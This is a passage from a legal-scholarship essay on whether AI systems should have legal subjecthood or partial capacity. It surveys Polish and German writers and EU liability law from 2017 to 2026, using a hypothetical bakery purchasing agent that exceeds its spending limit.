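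This is close to Kurki's bundle theory, and Wojtczak accepts its "general spirit" but not all its details, though she does not list her disagreements. One difference is her treatment of animals. She equates legal subjecthood with legal personhood and counts animals as subjects, although a few protections would not make a cluster in Kurki's sense. She also borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the idea that such concepts ascribe rather than describe, so a judge who calls something a legal subject assigns it a status. The entity's participation in social life exists before that status and gives the lawmaker a reason to act.

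Because Księżak distinguishes subjecthood from personhood, he and Wojtczak need a formula that works with either term. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity* (2023) proposes that AI should have subjecthood that is "punctual, contextual, and limited" to the areas in which its social role justifies it. This subjecthood need not resemble that of human beings or companies. Their main example is copyright. Wojtczak reports that they want the law to recognise AI as the author of what it creates, with narrow personal rights and perhaps some conditional property rights.

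Under Schirmer's function test, the purchasing agent had no claim to copyright in its cake-box specification. Under a test based on social role, it may matter that people treat the agent as the text's author, but that role does not determine what right the agent should have. A label could show readers where a text came from, and an author's personal rights normally protect someone who can care about being named. A robot that keeps an old man company has a more obvious social role than most software, but it is unclear which right follows from that role, or whether the right should belong to the robot or the man.

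### An electronic person without members

Rębisz's 2024 thesis is the most traditional of the Polish proposals because he asks what changes civil law would need. He was inspired by the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion of a status for advanced robots, and he also uses its term "electronic person" for an AI with legal capacity. The term fits poorly with the idea of a legal subject that is not a person, but Rębisz does not propose to copy the legal position of human beings or companies.

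To qualify, an AI system would need a high degree of autonomy and the ability to perform tasks that require intelligence, to learn, and to interact directly with its surroundings, especially with people. Autonomy is the central condition but is not sufficient. Many current AI agents arguably meet all four conditions, but it is unclear whether training before release counts as learning, since the deployed model often does not change with use.

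Such a system could have capacity in some areas of legal life but not others. Rębisz rules out family law, which presupposes characteristics that only human beings have. He sees more similarity with legal persons, with the important difference that a company always acts through its organs, whereas an AI could generally act by itself. He expects three benefits: people harmed by AI could get compensation more easily, it would be clear who had made a declaration of intent, and works and inventions made with AI would have an identifiable author.

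Article 33¹ of the Civil Code, the provision on "defective legal persons", is a poor fit for this new subject because it relies on members who stand behind the entity's debts, and an AI system has none. Wojtczak argues that collective entities do not need human beings behind them either, since a partnership may consist only of companies, and a foundation may exist for the benefit of other legal persons. Her examples show that human members are dispensable, but an entity still needs members or assets to cover its debts. The companies in such a partnership can pay its creditors, and a foundation has assets of its own.

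A statute could make the AI's operator liable in place of members, but this would leave the bakery's supplier worse off. If the law treats the agent's order as the bakery's own, the supplier can claim the price from the bakery at once. If the agent were the debtor and the bakery only its guarantor, the supplier would first have to seek payment from an insolvent program.

Wojtczak suggests either giving the AI assets, provided by those who profit from its activity, or requiring insurance with a premium that depends on how often the system fails. An injured person could then claim against a single party without working out how much of the damage was due to the producer, user, trainer or data supplier. This would be a real advantage in a complicated case, but a legislature could achieve the same result by naming one company as the defendant and requiring it to insure.

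Giving an agent its own assets also creates difficulties. Jankowska pointed out in 2015 that a producer could give an agent a fixed sum and then try to escape further liability for a defective product, although Article 449⁹ of the Civil Code barred producers from excluding or limiting that liability. She asked, too, who would receive the profits if the agent traded successfully. If the producer received them while liability for losses was limited to the agent's funds, the arrangement would mainly protect the producer.

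An existing legal form, the special-purpose company, could also separate the assets. In *Prawne aspekty systemów sztucznej inteligencji*, Rojszczak considers placing the software and the property needed to run it in such a company, which would have full legal capacity from the start. He finds this impractical because the producer would still control the company, and he worries that it might in effect release producers from liability. He is more sympathetic to an electronic person whose rights and duties responsible people would exercise, much as a board acts for a company. This makes it clearer who is in charge than Rębisz's self-acting subject does, but it raises the same worry about producers, because they may well be the responsible people.

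### Effects without a new subject

Chłopecki considers AI from the point of view of the person dealing with it. He says that he can discuss the legal effects of ordinary AI without any hypothesis about self-awareness. He relies instead on a "lawyers' Turing test", which has four elements: the system can enter into legal dealings, no human being dictates the content of its acts, human control is absent or comes only afterwards, and the system adapts its conduct to needs or intentions, whatever their origin. To the other party, such a system looks like a human being. Lawyers may then speak of the system's knowledge or fault, but Chłopecki treats these words as a kind of metaphor.

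The test establishes only that the law needs a rule, which may not require a new subject. Rojszczak reports that Chłopecki, in an earlier edition of the book, proposed making the AI's "actual controller" (*faktyczny dysponent*) liable. This would move part of the burden from the producer to whoever has the system at their disposal. If there are several controllers, the law would presume that they act together. Rojszczak doubts that the presumption would resolve conflicts between them, and the bakery's case, in which several companies share control of the agent, supports his doubt. Still, if acting together made them jointly liable, an injured supplier could sue any of them, and they could argue about shares among themselves.

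Chłopecki does not oppose every form of AI subjecthood. He compares AI to a child whose growing independence eventually justifies separating its responsibility from that of its parents, and asks whether the law should one day do the same for AI. According to Rożnowska, he would also link AI self-awareness to legal subjecthood and civil rights.

She herself wrote in 2023 that AI acts without knowing that it acts or why, which is hard to reconcile with its making declarations of intent. A company has no mind either, but the law attributes to it the decisions of the people in its organs. Rębisz's electronic person would generally act without organs, so he could not rely on this attribution and would have to accept a declaration with no human will behind it.

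In November 2018 the Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs published a plan for a national AI strategy, in which a group of experts called for Poland to oppose efforts to give AI legal personality. Rojszczak quotes this passage and wrote his article partly in reply to it. The plan used the term *osobowość prawna*, the status of a legal person. Read literally, the experts' recommendation does not rule out legal capacity without personhood on the model of Article 33¹, but the wording alone does not show that they meant to leave room for it.

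Pałka (2025), in *Dyskusje na temat przyznania sztucznej inteligencji podmiotowości prawnej*, treats legal subjecthood for AI as purely a matter of legislative decision and asks what granting it would achieve. She thinks only partial subjecthood is worth considering, with rights and duties that the legislature sets in advance, and finds even its content hard to define. She rejects three arguments for it: that it would close gaps in liability, allow the law to attribute an AI's declarations to a human being, and let AI acquire copyright and similar rights. She concludes that these aims either are not worth pursuing or can be achieved by simpler, proven means.

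Her list nearly matches the benefits that Rębisz expects, and she has the stronger argument on two of them, because rules on attribution and compulsory insurance both work without changing the software's status. Copyright is less a technical matter, because one first has to decide whether anybody should own what an AI produces, and if nobody should, creating a new owner doesn't help.

Pałka considers only practical effects, so her conclusion does not apply to a being with interests of its own. The right to be taken into account that Pietrzykowski proposes would be a poor tool for allocating contracts or damages, but that is not its purpose. Wojtczak would also dispute Pałka's premise, because she thinks social life puts pressure on the legislature before it makes a decision. But she makes subjecthood for a merely useful participant depend on how useful it is, so in that case she still has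 to answer Pałka's question.

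## The dispute over liability gaps and the choices of European lawmakers, 2017–2026

The usual answer to Pałka's question about usefulness is that AI systems can cause harm for which nobody is liable. The European Parliament raised this concern in its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. According to its recitals, the traditional rules would not identify who must pay when a robot's autonomous decision caused damage, and they did not fit machines that choose their business partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts.

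In paragraph 59, the Parliament asked the European Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" six possible solutions. Five concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register of robots. The sixth was "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", which would give "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament also mentioned "possibly applying electronic personality" to robots that make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal with third parties independently.

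The resolution only asked the Commission to study this option. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, overstate the request when they write that the Parliament called on the Commission to give autonomous robots the status of an electronic person. Under paragraph 56, responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot, at least for the time being. The Parliament's definition of a smart robot also included "at least a minor physical support", so it is uncertain whether software that makes purchases from a rented server would have qualified.

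The register would have shown anyone dealing with a robot which fund covered damage it caused and up to what limit. The law could let injured people claim from such a fund without making the robot the debtor, as with the insurance that Wojtczak suggests.

### Three risks and three kinds of status

Gunther Teubner, a private-law scholar and legal sociologist in Frankfurt, believes that the liability gaps are real but does not want to make software a full legal person. In *Digital Personhood* (2018), he distinguishes autonomy, association and network risks and proposes a different legal status for each.

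The autonomy risk arises when a single software agent makes a decision that nobody foresaw. Teubner would make the agent a legal subject for limited purposes, acting for a human or corporate principal.

The association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, give the example of journalists who use software to sort a mass of leaked documents and then wrongly accuse someone of misconduct. The software worked as intended and the journalists checked its results carefully, so no individual made a mistake for which a court could hold them liable. In such cases, the law would treat the people and the software as members of one association and attribute the accusation to that association.

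The network risk arises when many programs react to one another, as in the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market. Teubner thinks personification fails here because nobody can tell which program acted. The state would instead define a risk pool, with the software as only one part of it, and hold those whose operations fell within the pool liable as compulsory members.

Only the first of these solutions uses partial legal capacity in the established German sense. To decide which software qualifies, Teubner proposes a three-part test of autonomy:

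1. The agent's program requires it to choose between alternatives.
2. The agent has to make this choice by optimising several criteria.
3. A programmer can neither explain the agent's behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it after the event.

The bakery's purchasing agent would pass Teubner's test if it weighed price, quality and delivery time in ways its developers could not predict or explain, but a program that reorders flour whenever stocks fall below 100 kilograms would fail. Teubner thinks the law has to respond when people delegate decisions under uncertainty, so the agent does not need consciousness, feelings or even the ability to learn by itself.

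The legal theorist Marietta Auer replied on the day his summary appeared. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (Auer 2019), she objects that the test describes only a technical risk, like those in construction and road traffic. In private law, autonomy means the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly through law, for instance by making contracts, and unpredictable behaviour does not meet that definition.

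Auer also rejects the sociological argument behind the test. Teubner describes a company as a chain of communications to which society attributes actions, and he regards software agents as information flows that can acquire the same social standing. Auer replies that even if software does communicate, that does not mean it needs a legal status. A manufacturer is subject to product liability whatever its legal form, and this liability does not give it legal capacity. She adds that if every social system needed a rights-holder, ecosystems would need one too, and that she would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats.

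The sociologist of law Alfons Bora supports Teubner in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2019), arguing that communication creates the "addresses" to which people attribute statements. The word "I" changes its reference whenever the speaker changes, and software can take a turn as speaker without having a will. This helps to explain how a supplier can treat an order as coming from a software purchasing agent. But it does not answer Auer's question of why the law should follow this practice, and Bora leaves the details of legal doctrine to lawyers. The case for a new status therefore depends on whether it improves the outcome of actual disputes.

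### An order for €14,000

Beckers and Teubner (2024), in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, cite a ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice treated software as a tool whose output counts as the user's own declaration. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction when the software itself decides whether to contract and on what terms. Some lawyers defend the fiction by appealing to human dignity. Teubner replies that if delegating such decisions to software violated the constitution, the state would have to ban the delegation rather than allow it and pretend it had not happened.

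Schirmer's software agent, like his servant, would make its own declaration in its principal's name. Forster and Rieder explain that the law cannot simply treat the software as a messenger, because a messenger delivers someone else's declaration and the software produces the declaration itself. The law also cannot give the software only the capacity to act, because under the BGB that capacity presupposes legal capacity.

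In a hypothetical case, a bakery allows its purchasing system to spend up to €10,000 per order. The system orders €14,000 of flour from a mill that doesn't know about the limit. The mill spends €500 preparing the delivery, and the bakery then refuses the flour.

If the system is a tool, the order counts as the bakery's own. The mill may rely on what the order appears to mean, and a limit stored in the bakery's software does not change that meaning. The bakery therefore owes €14,000. It could try to avoid the contract for mistake under § 119 BGB, but a court might find that the bakery had sent the order the system was meant to send and merely regretted the result. Even if the bakery succeeded, it would have to reimburse the mill for the €500 the mill had wasted under § 122.

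If the system is an agent with partial capacity, its authority ends at €10,000. Under § 177 BGB, the contract binds the bakery only if the bakery approves it. (Article 103 of the Polish Civil Code has a similar rule.) If the bakery refuses, the mill can normally claim only against the agent personally, under § 179. Forster and Rieder see a gap here because the agent has no assets.

Two further rules might help the mill. If the bakery had repeatedly paid for orders above the limit, a court could hold it to this one because those payments had made the system appear authorised to place such orders. A court might also hold the bakery responsible for the system's conduct during the negotiations under § 278 BGB, the rule on helpers, and the mill could then recover its wasted costs.

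| Status of the system | Circumstances | What the mill can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The order counts as the bakery's own | €14,000 from the bakery, in return for the flour |
| Tool | The bakery successfully avoids the contract for mistake | €500 from the bakery |
| Agent | The bakery approves the order or has created an appearance of authority | €14,000 from the bakery, in return for the flour |
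| Agent | The bakery refuses, but has to answer for the system's conduct in the negotiations | €500 from the bakery |
| Agent | The bakery refuses and no further rule applies | A worthless claim against the system |

In this example, partial capacity mainly protects the bakery, at the expense of a mill that could not have known about the limit. The fiction Teubner criticises leaves no liability gap for the mill, but his proposal could create one unless a rule made the principal liable for unauthorised orders.

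The first of Auer's two objections to treating software as an agent is that an agent has to make a declaration of its own, which normally requires awareness of making one, and software has no such awareness. She says that inferring a declaration from the need for an analogy is like Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Teubner relies on the Federal Court of Justice, which no longer requires actual awareness. It asks whether others may understand the conduct as a binding declaration and whether the person making it should have recognised this. He thinks programmers can build knowledge of the relevant social norms into software. Auer answers that even an objective standard does not establish a social norm under which people understand the output as the software's own declaration. In the example, the mill probably thinks it has an order from the bakery and does not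 care who or what composed it.

Auer's second objection is that the threat of having to pay discourages human agents from exceeding their authority but has no such effect on software. She suggests programming the system not to exceed its authority instead. This is convincing for a spending limit, because an ordinary payment program can block every order above €10,000, however unpredictable the AI system is. An instruction such as "accept only reasonable delivery terms" is harder to enforce this way. The threat of liability can still influence the people who choose and configure the system, but this is a reason to make those people liable.

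### Breaches of contract and unlawful decisions

The gap is more serious when software performs a contract badly. Under § 278 BGB, a debtor is responsible for the fault of people who help to perform an obligation, just as for their own fault. Article 474 of the Polish Civil Code contains a similar rule. If software is only a tool, it cannot be such a helper, so the customer has to show that the operator broke a duty. According to Teubner, an operator who proves they did everything correctly is not liable, and the customer bears the loss. He considers this unequal treatment, because the operator would have been liable if a human employee had made the same mistake. Limited legal subjecthood would let the software count as a helper under § 278.

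Beckers and Teubner apply this to a claim by Li, a Hong Kong investor. An investment broker had used a computer called K1 to predict US stock futures from investors' mood online. On 14 February 2018, Li lost over $20 million because of a stop-loss order, which sells an investment when its price falls to a set level. Li sued the broker for $23 million. If the broker owed Li careful portfolio management and delegated this duty to K1, Beckers and Teubner would hold the broker liable for K1's breach. K1 would need only the capacity to perform or breach the broker's duties.

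However, a large loss does not prove a breach, because a careful human manager might have placed the same order. A court would therefore need a standard for judging K1's decision. Beckers and Teubner call the order unlawful, but the facts they give do not show what K1 should have done instead.

Outside contract, many German writers want strict liability, under which the operator of a dangerous thing pays for the damage it causes even without fault. Teubner considers this a mistake. Strict liability applies to the lawful use of dangerous things, whereas the problem with software is that it may make an unlawful decision, such as one that violates someone's right to their reputation. Often a court can establish that such a decision was unlawful only by weighing competing interests. Strict liability also usually excludes purely financial loss. Teubner would therefore treat the software as a wrongdoer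 and make its operator liable for its unlawful decisions.

Auer disputes that an uncompensated loss is a liability gap. Damages are the exception in private law, and the owner of a thing normally bears the risk of accidents. In her view, most harm is accidental in the legal sense and goes uncompensated without anyone finding this scandalous. Where compensation is justified, the law can impose stricter duties on the people who program and use software, or make them prove that they were careful. As with agency, she sees no point in treating software as a helper, because the threat of having to reimburse its principal would not make it more careful.

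Beckers and Teubner developed the scheme further in *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022) and revised it for the German edition of 2024. They keep the three risks and assign vicarious liability to autonomous agents, enterprise liability to associations and a collective fund to networks. In the German edition, they insist that nobody is liable under current law when software makes a harmful decision and the people involved have broken no duty. Ochs (2025), in *Einzelbesprechung Künstliche Intelligenz*, a review of the book, reports the further argument that people who deploy software will use it too much for risky activities if they are immune from liability. This counts against Auer's comparison with accidents, since an operator who profits from delegating thousands of decisions is in a different position from someone whose roof tile falls in a storm.

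Beckers and Teubner also reply to economic reasoning like Auer's. They accept that incentives matter but think economic analysis pays too little attention to compensating victims. They argue that delegating a task creates a relationship between two actors, so the law has to recognise the software as an actor at least in part. They think courts could do this without new legislation, since courts have granted legal subjecthood to associations before. But those associations had members, unlike a software agent, which has only its user.

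The argument from equal treatment justifies making the broker liable for K1, but the broker could be liable even if K1 had no legal capacity. A legislature could extend § 278 to software that does the work of a human helper. In November 2019, an expert group advising the Commission recommended extending vicarious liability in a similar way and considered legal personality unnecessary.

Who should pay is also disputed. Beckers and Teubner would hold only the user liable under the rules on agents, because the user chose to delegate the task. Manufacturers would remain subject to product liability. User liability would be a heavy burden for a bakery that only rents its AI purchasing agent.

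### What European lawmakers chose

By 2020 the European Parliament had abandoned the idea of electronic persons. Its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (20 October 2020) states in paragraph 7 that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". The Parliament accepted that it can be impossible to trace harm to a particular human decision. But it reasoned that harm caused by AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so the law can hold liable those who create, maintain or control the risk. This reasoning also weakens the case for partial capacity, although the paragraph mentions only legal personality.

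The draft regulation attached to the resolution would have made operators of listed high-risk systems strictly liable. It would have presumed operators of other systems to be at fault unless they proved sufficient care, so Teubner's careful operator would often have avoided liability. The Parliament had a better answer for the bakery than Beckers and Teubner did, because it counted both the business that uses a system and the company that continuously controls its technology as operators. An injured person could have claimed the full amount from either, and the operators would then have divided the cost according to their degree of control.

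The Commission did not adopt this draft. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, neither of which gave AI a legal status. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sued under national fault rules over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Claims would still have depended on the fault of a human or a company. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement, and it did so later that year.

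The other proposal became Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. Member states must implement it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The German government adopted a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025. Poland's existing rules on dangerous products are in Articles 449¹ to 449¹¹ of its Civil Code.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release.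 These rules are close to what Auer expected, since they place stricter duties on companies and ease the burden of proof without changing the status of software.

### The remaining gaps

The directive closes much of the gap for physical harm. If a defective household robot injures someone, the manufacturer is liable even if nobody can explain the robot's decision. The claim still fails if the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, or if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A harmful autonomous decision does not necessarily prove that the product was defective, so some of Teubner's autonomy risk remains.

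Only human beings can claim under the directive, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It also does not cover purely financial loss, so Li's trading losses and the mill's wasted €500 would fall outside it. Whether the broker is liable for K1 still depends on national contract law and on how courts apply rules such as § 278.

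Contract formation also remains a matter for national law. Courts can continue to treat the €14,000 order as the bakery's own, which protects the mill but leaves the bakery with a contract it tried to prevent. A legislature could protect the bakery, without giving the software legal capacity, by letting the bakery withdraw from unforeseeable orders if it pays the supplier's costs.

The directive only partly covers the association and network risks. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, which helps when it is unclear how much each contributed. But a person whose reputation suffers because of the journalists' mistake has no claim under the directive for that harm alone, and neither does an investor who loses money in a flash crash. Beckers and Teubner propose a fund for crash losses, financed by small fees from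 the users and producers of trading software. It would pay only if the programs had broken a rule, since ordinary price swings are part of investing. The fund would need an authority to run it, but the trading programs would not need legal capacity.

Jurists have continued to examine electronic personhood since lawmakers turned away from it. In *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, Hawighorst (2026) uses legal doctrine and philosophy to ask on what grounds the law might recognise an AI system as an electronic person.
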